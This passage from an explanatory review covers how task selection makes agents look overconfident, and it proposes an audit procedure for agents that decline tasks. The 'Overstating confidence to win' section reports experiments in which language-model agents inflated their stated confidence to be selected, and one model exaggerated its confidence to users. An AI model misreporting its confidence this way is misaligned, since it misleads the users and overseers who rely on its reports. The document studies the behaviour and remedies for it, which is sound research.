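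This arrangement favours agents whose confidence estimates have large errors. Suppose agent A completes 60% of tasks and always states 0.6. Agent B completes 50%, but states 0.7 on a random half of the tasks and 0.3 on the rest. Each agent's average confidence matches its success rate. B wins every task it rates at 0.7, and A wins the others. The winners state an average of 0.65 but succeed 55% of the time, so they are overconfident by ten points. The system also completes fewer tasks than if it had given them all to A. Recalibration would solve both problems. B's estimates don't predict which tasks it will complete, so its calibrated confidence is always 0.5 and A wins every task.

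### Why calibrated agents can still be overconfident when they win

An agent that is calibrated at every confidence level stays calibrated on the tasks it wins only if the other agents' bids carry no further information about its chances of success. The bids often do carry such information, because a task that is hard for one agent is probably hard for the others.

Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and two equally able agents each complete 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones. Each agent judges a task's difficulty separately and is right 80% of the time. Its calibrated confidence is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.78 for a task that looks easy and 0.42 for one that looks hard. Each agent bids its confidence, the higher bid wins the task, and a coin toss settles ties.

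| How the task looks to the two agents | Share of tasks | Winner's confidence | Winner's success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to both | 34% | 0.78 | 0.86 |
| Easy to one, hard to the other | 32% | 0.78 | 0.60 |
| Hard to both | 34% | 0.42 | 0.34 |

Each agent is perfectly calibrated over all the tasks, but the winner states an average confidence of 0.66 and succeeds 60% of the time, a gap of six points. With five agents, the task more often looks easy to at least one of them, and the gap grows to 12 points. The calibration slope is 1, so the whole selection effect comes from a lower success rate at the same stated confidence.

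### The winner's curse in auctions

Bidders face the winner's curse in common-value auctions, where the prize is worth the same to every bidder but nobody knows exactly how much. The winner has probably overestimated the prize's value, and loses money unless its bid allowed for this. The curse gets worse with more bidders.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) ran such auctions with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Each bidder received a noisy estimate of the prize's value, was told to maximise its expected profit, and then submitted one sealed bid.

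| Bidders | Mean profit when the winner pays its own bid | Share of those winners who made a profit | Mean profit when the winner pays the second-highest bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −2.54 | 24% | +1.30 |
| 5 | −4.40 | 6% | +0.07 |
| 6 | −5.46 | 4% | −2.82 |
| 7 | −5.55 | 0% | −2.83 |

In the paper's standard common-value setting, the prize was worth between 20 and 29. If these auctions used the same range, winners in auctions with seven bidders paid about 30 on average, more than the prize could be worth. People make similar mistakes. In a 1986 experiment by John Kagel and Dan Levin, which Shah and colleagues cite, winners lost about $1.68 with four bidders and $3.68 with seven.

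Extra reasoning reduced the error but did not eliminate it. GPT-5-mini, which reasons at length before bidding, bid almost exactly the theoretical amount when each bidder knew what the prize was worth to it. In common-value auctions where the winner paid its own bid, GPT-5-mini's bids still differed from the theoretical ones by 30% on the paper's scale, compared with 60% for GPT-4o.

A bidder in an auction can lower its bid to allow for the fact that winning is evidence it overestimated the value. An agent that states its chance of success has less reason to make this adjustment, because it is usually asked how likely it is to complete the task, without the condition that every other agent is less confident.

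Zhuang, Su and colleagues (2026), in *StartLux-Decision*, measured the effect on confidence directly. They used a nine-billion-parameter model to rate the answers to a question. Answers rated between 80% and 90% were right 92% of the time when assessed one by one. When the system kept only the highest-rated of 32 answers, the kept answers in that same range were right 78% of the time. The ratings all came from one model, and nothing rewarded a high rating, so selection alone turned underconfidence into overconfidence. A likely reason is that if the best of 32 answers rates no higher than 90%, the question is probably hard.

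Zhuang and colleagues reduced the problem by recalibrating confidence for the selection rule in use. Across 184 settings, this brought the gap between confidence and accuracy to within 2.7 points.

### Ranking agents on the same task

An agent that chooses its own tasks may only need to know which ones are hard, but a system that chooses among agents for the same task needs confidence estimates that distinguish the agents that will succeed from those that won't.

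*What Confidence Routing Is Actually Doing* (Jiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) studied three copies of gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI's open model, as they discussed 4,181 olympiad mathematics problems. In each round, every copy proposed an answer with a confidence, and the most confident copy then spoke to the group. Over all the proposals, confidence had an AUROC of 0.72. But the most confident copy was right in only 49.7% of rounds, compared with 49.0% for a copy picked at random and 54.9% for picking a correct copy whenever there was one. When some copies were right and others wrong, confidence scored only 0.57 on a measure of how well it ranked them, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. In most rounds the copies were all right or all wrong, so there was little to gain from choosing well.

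With another model, Gemma 4 31B, picking the most confident copy did worse than picking at random, by 5.6 and 11.2 points on the two sets of questions Jiang and colleagues tried. Confidence had an AUROC of only 0.54 on one set and 0.44 on the other.

Recalibration reduced gpt-oss-120b's expected calibration error from 0.278 to 0.008 but, like Platt scaling, left its AUROC unchanged at 0.72. Recalibration can change which agent ranks first only if it corrects some agents more than others, as it does with agents A and B.

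### Agora: recalibrating the bids

Zhou, Leonardis and Feng (2026), in *Agora*, built an auction in which language models bid for the steps of a larger problem. On some benchmarks, a planning model first splits the problem into steps; on others, the benchmark supplies them. Each candidate model states its confidence that it can do a step, and the system recalibrates that number and calculates

bid = (calibrated confidence)^γ − β × cost

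The cost combines price and speed on a scale from 0 to 1. The exponent γ is at most 1, and lower values shrink the differences between high confidences. The weight β sets how much cost matters. For example, suppose γ is 0.5, and one model has a calibrated confidence of 0.81 and a cost of 0.8, while another has a confidence of 0.64 and a cost of 0.2. If β is 0.1, they bid 0.82 and 0.78, so the more confident model wins. If β is 0.5, they bid 0.50 and 0.70, so the lower-cost model wins. The main experiments set β to 0.001, so cost had little effect except to break ties.

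The recalibration step learns from results on public benchmarks. It groups similar tasks, fits a correction for each group, and sorts the corrected values into bins to bring them closer to observed success rates. A second correction can adapt during use if the system receives feedback on which answers were right. Recalibration reduced expected calibration error from 0.222 to 0.023 for Grok 4.1 and from 0.182 to 0.100 for Qwen3-VL, which also handles images.

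The table gives the percentage of correct answers on five benchmarks. Each used a pool of two models.

| Benchmark | Better single model | Random choice of model | Auction, raw confidence | Auction, recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 89.5 | 76.7 | 90.0 | 93.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (academic knowledge) | 68.1 | 66.3 | 67.5 | 71.9 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 44.2 | 42.3 | 42.3 | 44.4 |
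| SPIQA (questions about scientific papers) | 48.2 | 44.4 | 46.9 | 56.9 |
| MathVision (mathematics with images) | 53.3 | 50.0 | 49.3 | 55.3 |

With raw confidence, the auction did worse than the better single model on MMLU-Pro, SciCode, SPIQA and MathVision. On SciCode and MathVision, it did no better than a random choice. Recalibration improved the result on every benchmark, though on SciCode the auction still only matched the better single model.

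Some of the gains on AIME and MMLU-Pro came from splitting the problems into steps, which alone raised the single model to 90.0% on AIME and 70.0% on MMLU-Pro. The auction with raw confidence scored the same on AIME and 2.5 points lower on MMLU-Pro. The system reached 71.9% on MMLU-Pro with the correct answers as feedback, and 70.7% without them. AIME has only 30 problems, so the 3.3-point gain from recalibration is one problem.

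The strongest result is on SPIQA, where Grok was better at finding the relevant material and Qwen was better at reasoning about it. The auction gave Grok 81% of the retrieval steps and gave Qwen many of the harder reasoning steps.

The auction with raw confidence did beat the better single model on a sixth benchmark, MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer. It scored 51.4, compared with 44.1 for the single model and 54.3 for the recalibrated auction. But choosing a model at random scored 50.4, so raw confidence contributed little to the improvement.

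Zhou, Leonardis and Feng do not report the average confidence of the winning bids, so the selection effect is unknown.

### Overstating confidence to win

Even when agents report their confidence honestly, selection favours reports that are too high. An agent that benefits from winning may also report more confidence than it has. Recalibration is a weak remedy for this exaggeration because if every agent learns to report 0.99, the reports no longer show which agent is best, and no correction can restore that information.

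*The Confidence Game* (2026) separates the confidence an agent reports from the information it has by telling a language model its true chance of success on each task. The model then chose what confidence to report to a user deciding whether to delegate the task. It reported high confidence on 56% of the tasks where its true chance was low. The model weighed its fee against its reputation and exaggerated less than the paper's theory predicted.

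In *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had six agents, running on three different models, compete to be selected. Each agent found documents for 200 web searches, and the two most confident were to be selected. The researchers recorded each agent's initial confidence, kept its documents unchanged, and asked for its confidence again under three different rules. Because the work and evidence stayed the same, any difference in confidence between the rules came from the incentives. The table's last column covers only the agents whose initial confidence was too low for selection.

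| Rule for the second report | Mean change from the neutral report | Agents that moved above the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral request | 0 | 0% |
| Selection earns a benefit | +0.218 | 95.8% |
| Selection earns a benefit, and accuracy earns a Brier score | +0.070 | 51.6% |

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that an agent gets its best expected score by reporting what it believes. That is no longer enough when the report also decides who is selected. If an agent believes its chance of success is q and reports r, its expected squared error is

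q(1 − r)² + (1 − q)r² = (r − q)² + q(1 − q)

The second term doesn't depend on the report, so overstating by d adds d² to the expected error. Let η be the weight of the score in the agent's payment, and b the benefit of selection. An overstatement that wins selection then pays whenever

b > ηd²

Suppose an agent believes its chance of success is 0.60, the cutoff is 0.70, b is 0.05 and η is 1. If it reports 0.71, it loses 0.11² = 0.012 and gains 0.05, so it benefits from overstating. If the cutoff were 0.90, it would lose 0.096 by reporting 0.91, so it would do better to report honestly. Raising η to 5 also removes the incentive to overstate in the first case, because the loss rises to 0.061. But an agent that believes its chance is 0.65 would still lose only 0.018 by reporting 0.71. However large η is, an agent close enough to the cutoff gains by overstating.

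In Zhou, Zhang and colleagues' experiment, b and η were both 1. Since d is less than 1 for any agent with some chance of success, every overstatement that won selection was profitable. The agents that stayed below the cutoff under the Brier rule therefore gave up a gain, assuming the others reported honestly. They may not have worked out the payoffs. When a tool listed the expected payoff of each possible report in a separate test, 75.3% of agents moved above the cutoff under the same rule. The payoffs existed only in the instructions, so the experiment shows how models respond to a stated incentive. It doesn't measure how often they overstate their confidence without one.

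### Paying agents to report honestly

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues propose a payment rule, the Audited Pivot Scoring Mechanism, that makes honest reporting the best choice. It cancels the benefit of being selected, pays selected agents for work that proves good, charges each agent for the loss it causes the agents it displaces, and adds a Brier score that rewards accurate confidence.

Suppose there is one place, good work is worth 1, and the best rival reports 0.70. An agent that believes its chance is 0.60 could win by reporting 0.71. It would then expect to gain 0.60 from its work but lose 0.70 for displacing the rival, a net loss of 0.10, and its Brier score would fall by another 0.012. If it believed its chance was 0.80, it would win with an honest report and expect to gain 0.10.

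The Brier score requires a result for every agent, including those that were not selected. To avoid checking everything, the system checks a random sample of all the candidates' work and divides the payments that depend on results by the probability that the work is checked. If that probability is 30%, a payment of 0.9 becomes 3.0 when the work is checked and zero otherwise, so its average is still 0.9. The probability must not depend on the agents' reports. If the system checked only the selected work, an agent could affect whether it received a score by changing its report, and nobody would learn how accurate the other agents' confidence was.

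Rare checks make the payments erratic. With a 10% chance of checking, the variance of the payments was 15 times as high as with full checking in the search experiment, and 30 times as high in a second experiment on database faults. In more than half the rounds, the system checked nobody. Checking was also easier here than it would be for agents that bid before starting work, because every agent had already found its documents. An agent that has only bid would have to make a forced attempt before the system could check it.

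The mechanism guarantees honest reports only if the work is fixed before the agents report and the system knows exactly how much selection is worth to each agent. The agents must also care only about their average payment in the current round, and they must not collude. When the benefit of selection was 5% higher or lower than the system assumed, the mechanism made the same selection as honest reports would have in only 46.5% of cases, compared with 100% when the assumed benefit was exactly right.

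A simpler rule worked about as well in the test with the payoff tool. It cancelled the benefit of selection and kept the Brier score, but left out the payment for good work and the charge for displacing others. Under the simpler rule, 2.1% of agents moved above the cutoff, compared with 0.8% under the full mechanism and 75.3% under the Brier score alone. The full mechanism's main advantage came when agents made errors in calculating their payoffs. At one level of error, the selection changed in 11.2% of cases under the full mechanism and 18.6% under the simpler rule.

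Agents can report their confidence honestly and still be wrong. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues also tried a method in which the agents improve their estimates together. It made the estimates more accurate overall, reducing their mean squared error from 0.414 to 0.198. But using the new estimates to choose the best two agents lowered the quality of the search results from 0.453 to 0.364, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

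*Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026) describes an auction in which the winner bears the cost of its overconfidence. Companies that provide models bid by stating their predicted chance of success and their cost. Each bid's score is the value of the task times the predicted chance, minus the cost, and the highest score wins. The winner pays an amount equal to the runner-up's score whether or not its work passes an evaluation, but receives the value of the task only if the work passes.

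Suppose a task is worth $10 and a provider bids a 0.8 chance of success and a cost of $2, for a score of 6. The runner-up scores 5. The provider receives $5 if it succeeds and pays $5 if it fails. If its estimate is right, its expected profit is 0.8 × $10 − $5 − $2 = $1. If its true chance is 0.6, its expected loss is $1.

This rule doesn't require checking the losers, but it does not reveal each provider's true confidence, because only the score matters and a provider can overstate both its chance of success and its cost without changing that score. The proof that honest scores are best also assumes that a provider would learn nothing new about its own chances from rival bids. When all the providers face the same uncertainty about how hard a task is, that assumption fails and the guarantee becomes approximate.

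A model may not bid its true value even when the auction's rules make that the best strategy. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026), two models faced the same auction of this kind. Llama 4 Scout's winning bid equalled its true value in all 30 trials, while Llama 3.1 8B's did so in one.

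## Records from outside the laboratory

People choose which goals to announce, and companies choose which of their AI systems' results to publish. Records of these choices cover far more work than the experiments do, but they usually lack a probability stated beforehand, results for the declined tasks, or both, so they can't be used to measure a selection effect.

### Bets on people's own goals

On Manifold, a prediction market that uses play money, anyone can post a yes-or-no question for others to bet on, and the price serves as a probability. Many users ask about themselves, for example whether they will finish a draft by Friday. In *Crowds Believe in You*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) compared 6,150 of these personal markets with markets on external events, such as elections.

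The final prices of the personal markets averaged 49.4%, but only 45.0% of those markets ended in a yes, a gap of 4.4 points. For markets on external events, the gap was 0.9 points. The difference between the two kinds of market shrinks from 3.5 to 2.2 points after adjustment for their size, length and price. The gap in personal markets was widest where the outcome was still uncertain, reaching 9.4 points for final prices between 20% and 80%.

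These prices don't measure the users' own confidence. A user can set the opening price, but 95% of the personal markets opened at the default of 50%. The table shows how much personal markets overstated the chance of a yes, compared with external markets at the same price.

| Time | All personal markets | Markets in which the user never traded |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | −3.0 points | +1.2 points |
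| One day after opening | +2.4 | +5.5 |
| One week before closing | +5.3 | +7.6 |

The overstatement therefore appeared after other people began to trade, and it did not depend on the user's own bets. On the first day, other traders lowered prices on external events by an average of 4.5 points, toward the rate at which such events happen. They lowered prices on personal questions, excluding those about unwanted outcomes such as falling ill, by only 0.8 points. Earlier laboratory research found that observers are usually less optimistic about a person's plans than the person is.

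The users' own trades made prices more accurate on the whole. They accounted for 38% of the price movement toward the eventual outcome, compared with 9% for the creators of external markets. Nearly half of the users' contribution came in the last day. Users may have known how their work was going, but they could still influence the result and usually reported it themselves.

The study is therefore indirect evidence about people who choose their own tasks. It shows that onlookers overestimate how likely people are to meet the goals they announce. Chen and colleagues suggest that onlookers may share the person's hopes or may know too little about the person's habits, and neither explanation requires the person to be overconfident. The data also exclude goals that users considered but did not post.

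When Chen and colleagues fitted a curve to the final prices of personal markets, a price of 50% corresponded to a success rate of 39%, a price of 80% to about 77%, and a price of 90% to about 90%. Overstatement would therefore be smaller among the highest-priced goals than among all goals, as the theory predicts for a slope above 1. However, some prices were high because traders already knew the goal had been reached, so the slope for forecasts made before the outcome was known could be lower.

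Recalibrating the prices with a correction learned from markets before 2025 improved the Brier score of later personal markets by only 1.5%, which could be chance. The prices' main weakness was poor discrimination, which recalibration doesn't change.

### Cost overruns in approved projects

Large public works usually cost more than planned. In a 2002 study of 258 transport projects, Bent Flyvbjerg, Mette Skamris Holm and Søren Buhl found that costs exceeded estimates by 28% on average, and that almost nine in ten projects ran over. They argued that honest errors would cancel out across projects and shrink as forecasters gained experience. Because neither had happened over 70 years, they concluded that promoters understate costs deliberately. In later work, Flyvbjerg also blamed optimism.

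*Cost Overruns and Demand Shortfalls* (Eliasson and Fosgerau, 2013) showed that honest forecasting errors need not cancel out among approved projects. In its model, forecasts of each project's costs and benefits contain random errors but are right on average over all the candidates. Because planners use the forecasts to decide what to build, the optimizer's curse applies, and approved projects tend to have higher costs and smaller benefits than forecast.

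Suppose every candidate project would cost $100 million and bring $100 million in benefits. Planners forecast each project's cost and benefit separately, with independent, normally distributed errors that have a standard deviation of $20 million. They approve the projects whose forecast benefits exceed their forecast costs, which are half of the total. The approved projects have average forecasts of $89 million in costs and $111 million in benefits, so they cost 13% more than forecast and deliver 10% less. The rejected projects would show the opposite pattern if they were built.

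Eliasson and Fosgerau applied their model to a database of transport projects and found that the selection effect could be substantial. They also found that the ratio of forecast benefits to forecast costs remained useful for choosing projects, even when both forecasts were very uncertain.

Those who blame optimism or deception can reply that selection alone produces a 28% overrun only if forecasting errors are large or planners approve few projects. In the example, the standard deviation of the errors would have to be about $39 million if planners approved half the projects, or $18 million if they approved one in ten. Real projects also differ in how worthwhile they are, which weakens the effect. And selection on forecasts can't explain overruns on projects that politicians choose for other reasons.

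The lack of improvement over 70 years is weaker evidence for optimism or deception, because selection would keep producing the same overruns if forecasts stayed equally noisy and planners kept choosing in the same way. The record does show that forecasters failed to correct for past overruns. Flyvbjerg recommends basing forecasts on how similar projects turned out. For a project already approved, this can make the budget more accurate whichever explanation is right, because the record of similar approved projects includes the effect of selection.

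### AI systems that withhold proofs

Some AI systems for mathematics decide which of their answers to put forward. In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran Aletheia, an agent that writes proofs and checks them, on 700 problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and listed as open in an online database. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that 212 answers passed the agent's own check as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them.

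| Verdict | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Valid, but not for the problem Erdős intended | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

Nine of the 13 correct answers turned out to have earlier solutions in the literature, and four seemed to be new. The number that seemed new had once been nine, but it fell as experts searched further.

The published results attach no probability of success to passing Aletheia's check, so they don't establish whether the agent was overconfident. If passing had meant a 30% chance that the proof was valid, Aletheia would have been almost perfectly calibrated, since 31.5% of the graded answers were valid. But if it had meant a 30% chance of solving the intended problem, the agent would have been overconfident by more than 23 percentage points.

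The team relied on Aletheia's check because it could not feasibly grade answers to all 700 problems, so the success rate on the other 488 is unknown. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against treating 13 in 700 as a success rate for proofs. The 13 include solutions found in the literature, and problems the database labels "open" may already have been solved.

In *First Proof*, a smaller test with known answers, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) published ten questions from their unpublished research and kept the answers encrypted until the deadline in February 2026. DeepMind ran two versions of Aletheia on the questions. Both answered the same six and, on the other four, either reported finding no solution or ran out of time.

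Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) report in *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* that a majority of the experts they consulted accepted an answer to each of the six questions, although the vote on one question was five to two. This result takes the better of the two versions' answers to each question. On its own, one version got four of its six answers right and the other got five, so the combined six out of six overstates how reliably either version decided when to answer.

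A Gemini model gave each answer a final automated review, which was the closest thing to stated confidence in this test. Ten of the 12 answers received its top verdict, meaning that the proof was "flawless, completely rigorous" and needed no changes. Experts accepted eight of those ten, using a looser standard that a proof should be publishable after minor revisions. With only ten answers, the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%.

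Before the deadline, the developers recorded verdicts on nine of the 12 answers, and they later reversed three of those verdicts. They had accepted one answer that turned out to have gaps and rejected two that were correct, one of them because of a miscommunication with an expert.

OpenAI, by contrast, published its model's attempts at all ten questions. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of them "have a high chance of being correct", according to Scientific American. In *Our First Proof submissions* (2026), published six days after the attempts, OpenAI put the number at five or more and withdrew its support for one of the original six. If "a high chance" means 80%, a calibrated forecaster should expect about one of the six to be wrong.

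These estimates came from OpenAI's staff, who had consulted experts. The model did not choose which answers to endorse. The staff had also suggested that the model retry promising approaches, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. OpenAI published the four attempts it had not endorsed, so outsiders could check those too. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (Liu, 2026) puts the total number of correct solutions at about five, which would mean that few or none of those four were correct.

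Two of OpenAI's five likely successes were on questions that both versions of Aletheia had left unanswered. Those questions were therefore within reach of another AI system, although Aletheia might still have failed them if it had tried.

An answer can be missing because of a technical failure rather than a decision to decline. In a later round of First Proof, referees appointed by the organisers accepted six answers from another agent and rejected two. *ProofCouncil* (2026), which describes the agent, reports that the agent gave no answer to one other problem because its connection to OpenAI's model kept timing out. Counting that problem as declined would make the agent look more selective than it was.

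### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In October 2026 OpenAI released a much larger set of results, 722 manuscripts written by an internal model. The company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the results into 372 groups, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026). If each group corresponds to one problem, the release covers about 9% of the problems attempted.

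OpenAI withdrew three of its 722 manuscripts because of errors less than 24 hours after releasing them (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It also revised 14 within days, according to Liu. Together these are about 2% of the manuscripts, but that is not an error rate, because about half were unverified at release.

Liu reports a stricter check, in which OSVerify, a proof-checking agent from Liu's own research group, found mistakes in all 11 of the OpenAI preprints it examined. Those 11 may not represent the other 711, and a mistake in a proof does not always make its conclusion false. The difference between 2% and 100% shows how much a measured error rate depends on who checks the work and how closely.

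### Why a low success rate is not overconfidence

The records differ in what they can reveal about calibration.

| Record | Probability stated beforehand | Who chose | Who judged | Declined cases checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manifold | Market prices, mostly set by others | The user | Usually the user | No |
| Transport projects | Forecasts of cost and benefit | Planners and politicians | Actual costs and use | No |
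| Aletheia, Erdős problems | No | The agent | DeepMind's team and outside experts | No |
| Aletheia, First Proof | No, only verdicts | The agent, then its developers | Experts consulted by DeepMind | No |
| OpenAI, First Proof | "A high chance" for six answers | OpenAI's staff | The organisers and other mathematicians | Yes |
| OpenAI, 722 manuscripts | None reported with these counts | OpenAI | OpenAI and outside researchers | Not publicly |

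None of these records includes an AI agent's own numerical probability of success for each task, so they can't show whether an agent was more overconfident on the tasks it chose. A success rate alone isn't enough to show this, because a calibrated agent may have good reason to submit work that will probably fail.

Suppose an expert needs two hours to check a proof, and a correct answer is worth 40 hours of the expert's time. A proof is then worth submitting if it has more than a 5% chance of being correct. An agent that states a 6.5% chance for each of 200 proofs and gets 13 right is perfectly calibrated, although 187 of its proofs fail. If it had stated 50%, the same results would make it overconfident by 43.5 percentage points.

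The incentive to submit weak work is stronger when someone else has to check it. In January 2026 Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the file-transfer tool curl, announced that the project would stop paying cash rewards for security reports, after it received a large number of poor submissions, many of them written with AI. Fewer than one in 20 of the reports received in 2025 described a real vulnerability. People chose to send these reports and did not have to state how likely each one was to be right.

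If a report costs $10 to produce and a confirmed vulnerability earns $500, sending the report is profitable on average when it has more than a 2% chance of being right. A sender who correctly estimates a 4% chance for each report can expect to profit even though about 96% of the reports will be wrong. The maintainers then have to read an average of 25 reports to find one real vulnerability.

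## How to audit an agent that picks its own tasks

An agent's ordinary logs, like most of the public records, contain no results for the tasks the agent declined. To measure the agent's overall calibration, an auditor must find out what would have happened on at least some of those tasks.

Researchers call this the selective labels problem. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju et al., 2017) gives the example of bail. A court learns whether a defendant will return for a hearing only if a judge releases them, so the records contain no such result for anyone kept in jail. Medicine has an older version called verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) explains that estimates of a diagnostic test's accuracy can be biased when doctors establish the true diagnosis only in patients they selected for further testing. According to *Advancing evaluation of AI systems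 when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025), the core problem is that the data were collected under the same decision system that researchers hope to improve.

Lakkaraju and colleagues' solution relies on differences between judges. A lenient judge releases some defendants whom a strict judge would have detained, and their outcomes help fill in those missing from the strict judge's records. An auditor could compare two versions of one agent in the same way if they differ only in their confidence threshold. This would work less well for two different agents, because success at a repair job depends on which agent attempts it.

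### Treating refusals as missing data

In *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers*, Choe, Gangrade and Ramdas (2023) treat each refusal as a missing result. They define a classifier's counterfactual score as the average score it would have earned if it had not been allowed to decline. For an agent that scores 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, this is the success rate it would have had on the whole task pool. An auditor needs that rate to calculate the pool's overconfidence gap.

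Estimating this score from accepted cases alone requires two assumptions. The first is that results are "missing at random", meaning that among cases with the same input, whether the classifier declines is unrelated to whether its answer would have been right. A classifier satisfies this on new test data because it decides from the input, without access to the correct answer. The second, positivity, is that the classifier has at least a small chance of answering every input.

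Agents can easily break both assumptions. An auditor who records only a task's type and length will compare tasks that differ in other ways. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) warns that evaluations mislead when unrecorded factors affect both the decision and the outcome. A reasoning model may also work out much of a solution before it accepts or declines. Its decision then depends partly on how that private attempt went, so it may accept a task on one run and decline the same task on another.

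Positivity fails completely for an agent with a fixed threshold of 0.5, because the agent never accepts a task it rates at 0.3. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) says positivity is rarely a reasonable assumption when people make the decisions, because they decide some kinds of case the same way every time. When the assumptions fail, the data may still narrow the answer to a range. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives such ranges for some measures of performance and gives single estimates only under versions of the same two assumptions.

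If both assumptions hold, Choe and colleagues can combine two sources of information. They predict the score on every case from its features, then correct the predictions using the cases the classifier answered. For an answered case, the estimate is

prediction + (result − prediction) / probability of answering

and for a declined case it is the prediction alone. Averaging over all cases gives the counterfactual score. Dividing by the probability gives more weight to answered cases of a kind the classifier usually declines.

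In a simulation with 2,000 cases, Choe and colleagues compared two classifiers that declined cases near their decision boundaries. With random forests as the prediction method, 95% intervals based on the predictions alone missed the true difference between the classifiers in 64% of runs. Intervals based on weighting alone missed it in 14%, and intervals from the combined method missed it in 5%, the correct rate for 95% intervals.

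Choe and colleagues also tested two image classifiers that shared the same network but declined below different confidence thresholds, 0.8 and 0.5. The stricter one accepted 20 percentage points fewer images and scored 0.06 higher on those it accepted. The combined method put the difference in the classifiers' counterfactual scores between −0.005 and 0.018, consistent with the true difference of zero. Fixed thresholds break the positivity assumption, but Choe and colleagues explain that the method worked here because the two classifiers happened to decline similar images and would have scored about equally on them.

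An auditor can force attempts by drawing declined tasks at random and having the agent attempt them. Every declined task then has a known chance of producing a result, and that chance doesn't depend on anything the auditor failed to record.

### The procedure

1. Fix the task pool before the agent sees it, and have someone other than the agent or its vendor choose the tasks.
2. Record the agent's confidence in each task before it decides whether to accept, along with the model version and instructions.
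3. Log every refusal, and keep decisions separate from technical failures such as a lost connection. If the agent accepts a task and later abandons it, count the task as accepted.
4. Once the agent has decided, draw some of the declined tasks at random, each with a known probability.
5. Have the agent attempt the drawn tasks in a sandbox, an isolated copy of its working environment, with the tools, time and budget it would normally have.
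6. Have graders judge the accepted and forced work by the same standard, without knowing which is which.
7. Weight each result by 1 divided by the task's chance of producing one. An accepted task has a weight of 1, and a declined task drawn with a 10% probability has a weight of 10.
8. Report coverage and the overconfidence gap on the accepted tasks, the declined tasks and the whole pool, with an interval for each gap.

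The choice of task pool can change how well judged an agent's refusals appear. Suppose an agent declines 600 tasks and could have completed 270 of them, or 45%. If a vendor adds 500 impossible tasks and the agent declines those too, the share it could have completed falls to about 25%. The agent seems better at recognising what it can't do, although its behaviour on the original tasks hasn't changed.

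Some declined tasks may be too dangerous to attempt even in a sandbox, or may depend on a live system that the auditor can't copy. Their results stay unknown, so the auditor should report the pool's success rate as a range. If 50 of 1,000 tasks fall into this group, the range is five percentage points wide before accounting for sampling error.

### A worked audit

Suppose an agent is offered 1,000 tasks, accepts 400 and completes 300 of them. The auditor samples 60 of the 600 declined tasks and requires the agent to attempt them. It completes 27.

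| Group | Tasks | Mean confidence | Success rate | Gap | 95% interval for the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 400 | 0.85 | 0.75 | +0.10 | 0.06 to 0.14 |
| Declined | 600, with 60 forced | 0.35 | 0.45 | −0.10 | −0.23 to 0.03 |
| Pool | 1,000 | 0.55 | 0.57 | −0.02 | −0.10 to 0.06 |

To estimate the pool's success rate, the auditor counts each forced success as ten, which gives 300 + 27 × 10 = 570 successes. Without the weights, the auditor would find 327 successes in 460 attempts, or 71%, and a mean confidence of 78%. The agent would look overconfident by seven points on the pool, because accepted tasks make up 87% of the attempts but only 40% of the offers.

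The selection effect is 0.10 − (−0.02) = 0.12. It also equals the share of tasks declined multiplied by the difference between the two groups' gaps:

selection effect = 0.6 × (0.10 − (−0.10)) = 0.12

This form makes the uncertainty easier to calculate. For results that are either 1 or 0, Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a success rate p over n independent tasks as √(p(1 − p)/n). The auditor recorded confidence for every task, so if we take mean confidence and coverage as known, the standard error of the selection effect is

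0.6 × √(0.75 × 0.25 / 400 + 0.45 × 0.55 / 60) = 0.041

The 95% interval is 0.12 ± 1.96 × 0.041, or about 0.04 to 0.20. The agent therefore leans further toward overconfidence on accepted tasks than on the pool, but the audit can't show whether it is overconfident or underconfident on the pool.

About 90% of the variance comes from the 60 forced attempts. Forcing about 185 attempts instead would narrow the interval to 0.12 ± 0.05. Adding accepted tasks would barely narrow it.

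Without any forced attempts, an auditor would not know whether the agent would have failed all 600 declined tasks, completed them all, or landed somewhere in between, so the pool's success rate could be anywhere from 0.30 to 0.90. The pool's gap could then be anywhere from +0.25 to −0.35, and the selection effect anywhere from −0.15 to +0.45, so even the sign of the effect would be unknown.

The audit also gives the calibration slope between the two groups, (0.75 − 0.45) / (0.85 − 0.35) = 0.6. To learn whether anything besides confidence affected the agent's choices, the auditor has to compare accepted and declined tasks with the same stated confidence. Suppose the agent accepted 80 tasks that it rated at 0.7 and completed 44, or 55%. It declined other tasks with the same rating, and when forced to attempt 40 of them, it completed 28, or 70%. The agent may be choosing harder tasks for reasons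 its confidence doesn't reflect. But the 15-point difference has a margin of error of 18 points, so the auditor would need more forced attempts at that confidence to tell.

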